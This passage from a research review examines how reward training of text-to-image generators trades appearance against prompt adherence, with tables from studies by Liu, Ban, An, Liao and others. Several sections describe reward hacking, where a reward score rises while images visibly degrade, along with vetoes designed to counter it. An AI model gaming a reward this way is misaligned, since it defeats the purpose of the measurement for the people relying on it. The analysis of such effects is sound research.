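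Liu and colleagues trained separate copies for object composition (measured by GenEval), text accuracy and preference (measured by PickScore), each with and without the penalty. They measured image quality on a separate set of prompts:

| Reward | Penalty | GenEval | Text accuracy | Aesthetics | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.63 | 0.59 | 5.39 | 4.07 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | – | 4.93 | 2.77 |
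| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | – | 5.25 | 4.01 |
| Text | No | – | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 |
| Text | Yes | – | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 |
| PickScore | No | – | – | 6.15 | 4.16 |
| PickScore | Yes | – | – | 5.92 | 4.22 |

GenEval rose from 0.63 to 0.95 with or without the penalty. Without it, DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77, which is reward hacking in the sense that the GenEval score rose while the images got visibly worse. With the penalty, training took longer, but DeQA fell only to 4.01 and aesthetics from 5.39 to 5.25. Liu and colleagues describe this image quality as essentially unchanged, which is fair given such small losses.

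The biggest gain was in the positions of objects, where accuracy rose from 24% to 99%. A reward for correct positions was enough to fix most of the errors, so the generator's design did not prevent it from learning "left of" and "above". Its original trouble with them is better explained by neglect of positions in its earlier training.

Some of the improvement comes from training on the test's format, because Liu and colleagues built the training prompts from GenEval's templates. But the generator also improved on tasks it wasn't trained on. When it was trained on prompts with two to four objects, its accuracy on prompts with five or six rose from 13% to 48%. On T2I-CompBench++, which uses quite different prompts, its score for positions in the plane of the picture rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while its score for textures fell slightly, from 0.734 to 0.724.

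### What preference training did to the same generator

Liu and colleagues did not report a GenEval score for the copies trained on PickScore. *DiffusionNFT* (2025), which presents a competing training method, fills this gap by testing three of the generators that they released:

| Reward | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 5.36 |
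| GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 5.32 |
| Text | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 5.32 |
| PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 5.90 |
| Five rewards together | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 6.01 |

Preference training with PickScore raised the aesthetic score from 5.36 to 5.90 and lowered GenEval from 0.63 to 0.54. In the control, a copy trained on text, GenEval rose slightly to 0.66, so further training does not always lower it. Together, these results are good evidence that rewarding appearance displaced compliance. The control is imperfect because the PickScore copy trained for about 4,000 steps and the text copy for about 2,000.

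The drift penalty probably did not prevent this loss. The aesthetic score of 5.90 is closer to the 5.92 that Liu and colleagues report for PickScore training with the penalty than to the 6.15 they report without it.

Preference training also raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.68. People may notice misspelled words more easily than misplaced objects. If so, a reward model trained on their votes would learn more about spelling than about object positions.

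The original generator failed 37% of the GenEval prompts, and the copy trained with PickScore failed 46%, so about four-fifths of the failures after preference training would have occurred without it.

The last row of the table comes from the DiffusionNFT method itself, with rewards from GenEval, text accuracy, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. A single generator reached 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on text. It also scored higher for aesthetics than the PickScore copy, although the aesthetic score was not among the rewards. Looks and adherence can therefore improve together, at least for this generator on these tests.

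Later studies generally support the value of limiting drift, but they also show that rewarding one kind of compliance can damage another:

- *Flow-DPPO* (2026) varied the strength of the penalty on FLUX.2-klein, a newer generator. A moderate penalty improved the final GenEval2 score without lowering any of the other rewards at the end of training.
- *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) trained a separate generator for each reward, as Liu and colleagues did. Its generators for composition and for preference improved with comparable or better image quality.
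- *FewStepRL* (2026) trained a generator that makes images in only a few steps, using a text reward alone. With one training method, text accuracy rose from 0.498 to 0.936, but aesthetics fell from 5.24 to 4.49 and GenEval2 from 0.363 to 0.244.

In the FewStepRL experiment, training the generator to spell accurately made it worse at everything else the paper measured, including prompt adherence. The amount of damage also depended on the training method. Two other methods reached text accuracies of 0.83 and 0.85, but the HPSv3 score fell from 12.86 to 7.58 with one of them and only to 10.64 with the other. A loss of compliance after training on preferences therefore does not by itself show that beauty and correctness conflict, because a narrow reward for correctness can do similar damage.

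### Adding a checklist to a preference reward

Ban and colleagues used their dependency-aware checklist as a reward as well as a test. After 1,000 steps of training on HPSv3 alone, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's HPSv3 score had risen by 33% and its checklist score had fallen by about 14%. The effect was much weaker with PickScore on another generator, FLUX.1-dev:

| Reward | Change in checklist score | Change in PickScore |
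|---|---|---|
| PickScore only | −1.1% | – |
| Checklist only | +6.8% | −2.5% |
| Both | +10.5% | +3.5% |

The dash marks a figure that the paper's text does not give.

The checklist score rose more with both rewards than with the checklist alone. HPSv3 and PickScore both learned from people's preferences, but the difference between them shows that the amount of displacement depends on the reward model and the generator.

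The way the rewards are combined also affects which images training favors. Suppose preference scores for a group of images have a standard deviation of 3, and checklist scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. Image A leads image B by 3 points on preference but meets 30 percentage points fewer of the checklist's requirements. If the training program adds the raw scores, A's total is higher by 3 − 0.3 = 2.7, and the checklist has little effect. Ban and colleagues instead divide each difference by the standard deviation of that type of score before adding. A's lead on preference becomes 1, B's lead on the checklist becomes 3, and B's total is higher by 2.

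Combining several preference rewards did not have the same benefit. In comparisons judged by a Gemini model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on four of them won only 38% against the original generator. The version trained on PickScore and the checklist did better with both Gemini and people. In 1,899 human votes, it won 56% of comparisons with the original, 56% with the PickScore-only version and 65% with the version trained on selected images.

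### Gates and vetoes

In October 2026, Ban and colleagues published a larger experiment on FLUX.2-dev, a generator with 32 billion parameters. Their preference reward came from a model trained on about 5 million Arena votes. Two model judges compared each trained version with the original on 1,000 prompts, and the table shows how often the trained version won:

| Reward | Gemini judge | GPT-5.4 judge |
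|---|---|---|
| Checklist only | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.417 |
| Preference and checklist | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Both, with a gated constraint reward | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| The same, with vetoes | 0.635 | 0.567 |
| Average of the last two generators | 0.660 | 0.572 |

The preference-only version tied with the original overall. But when the Gemini judge compared only how faithfully the images followed the prompt, the preference-only version won less than half the time, and its results got worse as training continued. Its aesthetics stayed level or improved. Ban and colleagues explain that a single preference score lets gains in looks make up for missing content, and that looks are easier to improve.

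Training on the checklist alone was even worse overall. The images lost detail, and some lost the requested style or scenery. Combining the two rewards helped but also created a new type of error. One prompt described children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator added a solid wooden horse on the table, which made a toy easier to recognize but contradicted the prompt.

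The constraint reward addresses such errors by penalizing things that the prompt didn't ask for. When it was applied to every prompt, it also removed harmless background details. Ban and colleagues therefore added a gate, which turns the reward on only when a language model classifies the prompt as strict. "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" is not, because it doesn't specify the rest of the picture. The gate raised the Gemini win rate from 0.605 to 0.642. In a check of 400 prompts, people agreed with the classifier 89.5% of the time.

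Vetoes deal with known forms of reward hacking. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures and found two recurring problems: meaningless text that nobody had requested, and photographic realism where the prompt asked for another style. When a detector finds one of these in an image, the training program changes the preference reward z to

z − max(z, 0)

A positive reward of 1.5 becomes 0, while a negative reward of −0.5 stays the same. Passing the check earns nothing extra, so the generator can't raise its reward just by satisfying the detector. When Ban and colleagues instead added the detector's verdict as another reward, the Gemini win rate was 0.526, compared with 0.635 for the veto.

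### Results in live votes

Ban and colleagues also entered their generators on Arena. The original FLUX.2-dev was rated 1,133, the version with the gated constraint reward 1,190, and the averaged generator 1,202. By Arena's formula, the averaged generator's 69-point lead means it should win about 60% of votes against the original. Arena voters therefore confirmed the improvement, although each rating has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points.

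The benefit of the gated constraint reward over the simpler combination is less certain. It is large with the Gemini judge but almost absent with GPT-5.4 (0.561 against 0.557). On 791 prompts from another benchmark, the two versions won 56.3% and 55.6% of comparisons with the original. Ban and colleagues also chose the best of five saved versions of each generator using the same 1,000 prompts as in the table, which could slightly inflate the table's results.

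Each experiment used only one random seed, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. The main outcome is also overall preference, so a rise from 0.589 to 0.642 could come from fewer wrong objects, better composition or both. It is little evidence of how well a generator follows rules that it has to infer.

The three training methods ranked in the same order on a second generator, Ideogram 4, when Gemini was the judge. The version trained on preferences alone won 26.6% of comparisons with the original, the version that combined preference training with the checklist won 40.1%, and the version with the gated constraint reward won 55.3%. All three runs included an extra reward for text because post-training could otherwise badly damage the generator's ability to write words.

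### From open generators to commercial ones

These experiments show that preference training can cause displacement. The clearest case is the drop in GenEval score after PickScore training, because the copy trained on text did not show it. The experiments also show that displacement is avoidable, since several generators improved in both appearance and adherence when the reward covered both. The underlying problem seems to be a reward that leaves something out, which can also happen when developers reward something other than appearance.

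It is less clear whether this explains the errors of commercial generators, because developers of closed models rarely publish their rewards and outsiders cannot tell whether they reward appearance alone. The report on Qwen-Image-2.0 is an exception. It describes an alignment reward that should help preserve ordinary prompt adherence, but not compliance with inferred rules like those in GENIUS.

Developers could settle much of this by publishing the same generator's scores for appearance and rule compliance before and after post-training, without revealing their rewards.

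## Experiments that test other explanations for the errors

Preference training can lower compliance in some open generators, but a finished generator may also break a rule for reasons unrelated to rewards for attractive images. It may interpret the task incorrectly, or interpret it correctly but be unable to draw the answer. The task may also be harder than making a clean picture because more steps can go wrong.

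Two generators with the same score can fail in different ways. Suppose generator A correctly infers what the picture should show in 60% of tasks and draws it correctly in 80% of those. Generator B infers it in 80% of tasks and draws it correctly in 60% of those. Both comply in 48% of tasks. If a researcher specifies what to draw, A's compliance rises to 80% and B's to 60%. Difficulty alone can also produce a gap between the share of pictures that look clean and the share that comply. A generator that succeeds 92% of the time at each of the two steps complies in only 85% of tasks, even if 92% of its pictures look clean.

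These explanations are compatible with the claim about training, since training for looks could make a generator worse at reading prompts or drawing. But if a clearer prompt removes most of the errors, the generator must still be able to draw the right content.

### Hints, quizzes and plans

An and colleagues ran tests of this kind on GENIUS, where generators score much higher on aesthetic quality than on rule compliance. They gave Nano Banana Pro and Bagel hints written by people, first as text alone and then as text with images. Scores rose substantially, but Nano Banana Pro gained much more than Bagel. Nano Banana Pro therefore resembles generator A in the example, and Bagel resembles generator B.

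In another experiment, the drawing tasks became multiple-choice questions about how the correct picture should look. Each question had one right answer, taken from the judge's hint, and three wrong ones. Models often picked the right description but then failed to draw it.

Planning and reflection helped both generators only slightly. For planning, the researchers turned on a reasoning mode before the generator produced a picture. For reflection, they gave the generator an evaluation of its first picture and had it generate the picture again.

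Two more tests changed the input. The first removed the context that defines the rule, and Nano Banana Pro's rule scores fell sharply on most tasks, as they should. They fell less on ambiguous expressions such as "a green hand," where a generator can get the right meaning by chance and where the score was already low. The second supplied the images separately from the text instead of next to the sentences that refer to them, and scores changed noticeably. The pictures to be drawn were the same in both formats, so the change probably comes from how the generators read the input.

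### Comprehension or execution

An and colleagues explain the errors in two ways that conflict as worded. In the abstract, they attribute the errors to "limited context comprehension rather than insufficient intrinsic generative capability," but in the analysis they attribute them mainly to "an execution gap rather than comprehension deficits." The results with hints support the explanation in the abstract, and the multiple-choice results support the one in the analysis.

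Neither test is decisive. Recognizing the right answer among four is easier than working it out, and a model can sometimes eliminate the wrong options without fully understanding the rule. A hint may do more than correct a misreading, because it can also spell out a texture or shade that the context only implies. It could also help a model that understands the rule but doesn't pass that understanding on to the part that generates the image, which is one explanation An and colleagues suggest.

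If Nano Banana Pro could already work out the answers, planning should have helped about as much as a hint, because the model could have written down the answer before drawing. Planning helped much less, which suggests that Nano Banana Pro often doesn't work out the full answer. The abstract therefore seems to describe Nano Banana Pro better, while the "execution gap" fits Bagel, which gained less even when it received the answer.

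A more direct test would be to have a model describe the required picture in its own words and then use that description as the prompt. Errors in the description would indicate a misreading, and errors that appear only in the picture would indicate a failure to draw.

### Redirecting Bagel's attention

An and colleagues also looked at Bagel's attention, the weights that determine how much each piece of the input influences each piece of the new picture. The weights were scattered across the input, with irregular spikes, rather than concentrated on the definition of the rule.

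To explain why this might matter, they prove that context affects a layer of the network in the same way as a change in its parameters. For a layer L with parameters W and b, an unfinished picture g, a context u and any other context u′, they show that

L(u, g; W, b) = L(u′, g; W + ΔW, b + Δb)

The changes ΔW and Δb depend on how differently the layer responds to the two contexts, so reading that "f makes an object melt" acts like a small training update. An and colleagues suggest that scattered attention makes this update too noisy to overcome what Bagel learned earlier. But the equation holds for any context, including one that a generator follows perfectly, so it can't show that scattered attention causes the errors.

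Their experiment tests the idea by changing the attention weights directly, without retraining Bagel:

1. Bagel reads the task and lists what matters in each input image. This might be "face" or "art style," "all" for an image that it has to edit, or nothing for an irrelevant one.
2. A program compares these keywords with each piece j of the input images and gives the piece a relevance score Sⱼ.
3. In some layers and at some steps of generation, the program adds a standardized version of this score to the attention score Aᵢⱼ, which links piece i of the new picture to piece j of the input:

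new Aᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ + λ(Sⱼ − μ)/σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the relevance scores, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. The network then divides the adjusted scores by √d, where d is the size of its internal vectors, and converts them into weights that add up to 1. Suppose two pieces start with equal attention scores, but one is a standard deviation above average in relevance and the other a standard deviation below. If λ/√d is 0.5, the more relevant piece gets about 2.7 (e¹) times as much weight as the other.

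The adjustment raised rule scores and lowered aesthetic scores on all five types of task:

| Task | Rules before | Rules after | Looks before | Looks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit patterns | 26.74 | 39.54 | 84.30 | 66.71 |
| Symbols | 29.61 | 36.54 | 76.32 | 67.11 |
| Image patches | 22.50 | 30.45 | 49.17 | 47.84 |
| Contradicting common knowledge | 22.28 | 23.67 | 74.75 | 57.78 |
| Ambiguous expressions | 33.49 | 34.22 | 53.67 | 52.75 |

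Consistency with the reference images also rose wherever the benchmark measures it, for example from 27.03 to 44.92 on implicit patterns. Bagel must therefore have had some ability to follow these rules that it didn't normally use. But rule compliance improved only slightly on the last two types of task.

Whether the adjustment is an improvement depends on how much weight appearance gets. Bagel's official total rose from 26.74 to 32.92, but appearance counts for only 5% of that total. A plain average of the scores for rule compliance and appearance across the five task types would have fallen from 47.3 to 45.7.

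### Why the adjusted pictures look worse

These results suggest a trade-off at generation time, since a single change raised rule compliance and lowered aesthetic quality. With the second judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, aesthetic scores also fell on all five types of task, and rule scores rose on four. But the two judges' scores differ on which type of task had the largest aesthetic drop. On ambiguous expressions, the aesthetic score fell by 13 points with Qwen2.5-VL-72B and by less than 1 with Gemini.

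A drop in copying could also explain the lower aesthetic scores. An and colleagues noticed that Bagel sometimes copies a reference image instead of making a new one, and a copied photograph can look excellent while breaking the rule. If the adjustment made Bagel copy less often, rule scores could rise and aesthetic scores could fall even if the images it generated itself looked as good as before.

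The scoring instructions also create some conflict, because they allow full marks for looks only if everything in the picture obeys the laws of physics. A picture that correctly follows an invented physical law could therefore lose points. This probably explains little of the 17-point drop on tasks that contradict common knowledge, because the rule score on those tasks rose by only 1.4 points.

Finally, the adjustment may disturb the network by creating attention patterns unlike those in training. Researchers could check this by adding random changes of the same size to the attention scores. If aesthetic quality fell just as much, following the rules would not be the cause of the drop.

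Even if this experiment showed a real trade-off, it would not be evidence that training for aesthetic quality caused it. Bagel has the same parameters before and after the adjustment, and a generator that had never received an aesthetic reward might respond in the same way. To test whether training plays a role, researchers would need to apply the adjustment to one generator before and after preference training and see whether it reduces aesthetic quality more after the training.

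### Putting the answer into the prompt

T2I-CoReBench, the benchmark in *Easier Painting Than Thinking*, helps to distinguish a model's ability to work out what to draw from its ability to draw it. Its 1,080 prompts fall into two groups. Composition prompts state everything the picture should contain, often 15 to 25 elements. Reasoning prompts leave some of it for the model to infer. For example, if a prompt says that someone squeezes a ripe tomato tightly in a fist, the picture should show juice bursting out.

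Most of the 28 generators scored lower on reasoning than on composition. The researchers then had OpenAI's o3, a language model, rewrite the reasoning prompts to state the implied content, and tested four generators again:

| Generator | Composition | Reasoning | Reasoning after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-Krea-dev | 56.0 | 44.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 78.0 | 49.3 | 72.7 |
| Nano Banana | 80.6 | 73.6 | 78.2 |
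| GPT-Image | 79.8 | 69.0 | 79.9 |

Rewriting the prompts removed about four-fifths of the gap for Qwen-Image and all of it for GPT-Image. These generators could draw much of the missing content once a language model had worked it out. The comparison may overstate the effect. o3, which did the rewriting, also wrote a third of the original prompts and checklists, so its rewrites may match the checklists unusually well. The reasoning prompts also tend to have fewer elements, which may make them easier to draw after rewriting.

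Some errors remained. In one case, the rewritten prompt explicitly asked for cars with square wheels, but the generator still failed to draw them, probably because wheels in the training images are almost always round.

Rewriting helped the weaker generators most, but the GENIUS hints helped the stronger one most. These results are compatible because stating the answer helps only a generator that can draw it but hasn't inferred it. Qwen-Image draws stated content well but often misses what a prompt implies. Nano Banana already infers much of what the T2I-CoReBench prompts imply, so it gains less from rewriting. Bagel scores only 46.4 on composition, so it often fails even when the prompt states everything.

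Bagel can also write out its reasoning before generating an image. This raised its reasoning score from 34.1 to 41.9 but lowered its composition score to 39.6, perhaps because the rewritten prompt left out things the user had requested. A change that improves one kind of compliance can therefore worsen another, without any change in how strongly the generator favors attractive images.

### Clearer prompts can also improve looks

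T2I-CoReBench doesn't score appearance, but Liao and colleagues measured both appearance and logic when they tried to improve the diagrams in AIBench. Some open generators misread the task so badly that they printed the text of the paper on the canvas instead of drawing a diagram. The researchers had Qwen-Max, a language model, turn the text into a structured prompt for Qwen-Image-2512. They also varied how Wan 2.6 received its prompts and corrected its pictures afterwards:

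| Generator and method | Mean logic | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 39.4 | 56.45 |
| Qwen-Image-2512, rewritten prompt | 58.1 | 59.35 |
| Wan 2.6, built-in rewriting off | 55.6 | 42.58 |
| Wan 2.6, rewriting by Gemini | 60.9 | 58.87 |
| Wan 2.6, normal settings | 69.4 | 51.50 |
| Wan 2.6, best of four pictures | 70.8 | 52.97 |
| Wan 2.6, edited by Nano Banana Pro | 73.1 | 54.21 |

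For Qwen-Image-2512, rewriting raised the overall score from 42.83 to 58.39, with gains in both logic and looks. Its accuracy on questions about where each output goes rose from 29% to 46%, so many connections were still wrong or missing. The generator did not change, so its training can't have removed its ability to draw the additional content it produced after rewriting.

Wan 2.6 normally rewrites prompts automatically. Switching this off lowered both scores, and most of the drop in the logic score came from missing components. Part of the gap between commercial and open generators may therefore come from the language models that rewrite their prompts rather than from how the generators were trained.

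Choosing the best of four pictures improved both scores slightly. The same vision-language model chose the pictures and later answered the test questions, which may have contributed to the improvement. Editing worked better, but the editor, Nano Banana Pro, is a stronger generator than Wan 2.6. The editing result shows that a diagram can become more accurate and more attractive at once, but it doesn't show that Wan 2.6 could have corrected its own mistakes.

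Most of these methods improved both logical completeness and aesthetics, although Liao and colleagues describe the two as "often inherently exclusive." The closest thing to a trade-off was with Wan 2.6, which scored 7 points higher for aesthetics with Gemini's prompt rewriting than with the built-in rewriting, but more than 8 points lower for logic.

### Captions that leave out the rule

A generator can also fail to learn a rule because its training captions don't mention it. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, published in July 2026, tested how much captions matter. The researchers trained 15 copies of a generator based on Bagel, using the same images and amount of computation but different captions. Some captions were ordinary prose of various lengths, and others were structured lists with separate fields for details such as objects, positions, attributes and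 relationships.

Longer prose hardly reduced the training loss, while structured captions with more information did. The researchers measured information by how much easier a caption is to predict for a model that can see the image. With G for this measure, the results fit

loss = 0.4549 − 0.0000845 × G

For example, leaving out the scene description lowered G by 42. The formula predicts a rise in loss of about 0.0035, which matches the measured rise.

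Leaving out the relationships between objects raised the loss by only 0.00007, about a fiftieth as much. The objects' positions still provided some of this information, but the result fits the earlier point that noise-removal training gives little weight to some content errors.

The copies trained on fuller captions also followed prompts better. GenEval2 scores rose from 46.8 with the sparsest structured captions to 57.7 with the fullest. A model judge preferred the pictures from the fullest captions, with wins exceeding losses by 26% of comparisons, so compliance improved without making the pictures less appealing overall. On this explanation, the errors would still come from training, but from captions that leave out content rather than from a reward for looks. The test prompts became more detailed along with the training captions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came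 from better training.

In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the generator fixed and changed only the language model that wrote its prompts. The score on GenEval++, another test of prompt adherence, rose from 46.4% with a model of 0.8 billion parameters to 86.8% with one of 397 billion. Most of the errors with the smaller model must therefore have come from its prompts.

The study reports alignment with the prompt and structural coherence separately, but does not report aesthetics. When four language models switched from prose to structured prompts without special training, alignment improved slightly and structure got slightly worse in every case. Training the prompt writer then raised structure from 4.9 to 7.6 out of 10 and alignment from 8.3 to 9.0. The small trade-off between them therefore seems to come from how the models wrote the prompts, not from a limit of the generator.

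The complete system, which combines this prompt writer with a retrained Qwen-Image, scores 84.8 for composition and 85.4 for reasoning on T2I-CoReBench. A control with the same additional training but ordinary prose scores 80.8 and 73.8. Reasoning therefore doesn't have to lag behind composition, although a large language model does much of this system's reasoning. The study's eight reasoning scores for Qwen-Image with its official prompt rewriter are identical to those for o3's rewriting in *Easier Painting Than Thinking*, so they aren't independent confirmation.

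### Diagrams drawn as code

Drawing with code avoids some errors because the code specifies the position of each line and label. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote AIBench's accurate but less attractive code diagrams in SVG, a text format for shapes and lettering. Questions about where outputs go were answered correctly 80% of the time from these diagrams, compared with 75% from Nano Banana Pro's.

Liao and colleagues then gave the code to image generators as a plan. Nano Banana Pro's diagrams scored 83.8 for logic and 55.05 for aesthetics, which is 1.5 points lower in logic and 12 points higher in aesthetics than the plain code. But Nano Banana Pro scored almost the same without the code, so the plan may have contributed little.

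When Qwen-Image-2512 was given the same plan as code, its logic score fell from 39.4 to 4.5 and its aesthetic score fell to 43.02. The code contained a nearly complete answer, but the generator couldn't use it. A low score after a hint can therefore mean that the hint was in a form the generator couldn't interpret, not that the generator can't draw the content.

Willison (2026), in *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, gives a practitioner's view without measurements. Willison prefers code for explanatory diagrams, posters and visualizations because the lettering is consistent and every element can be edited. For example, a person can reverse an arrow that points the wrong way in a code-drawn diagram without changing anything else. Willison thinks dedicated image models still have a place for photorealistic pictures.

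Code doesn't prevent every error. When Willison had Gemini 4 Neon draw a poster about the kakapo, a flightless parrot, some of the text didn't fit inside its shapes. The program Willison was using didn't show the model the finished poster, so Willison had to send it screenshots of the mistakes. But Willison finds that language models from the second half of 2026 are much better at visual design than earlier ones. The low aesthetic score in AIBench comes from an older model, so it may overstate how much aesthetic quality users now lose by choosing code.
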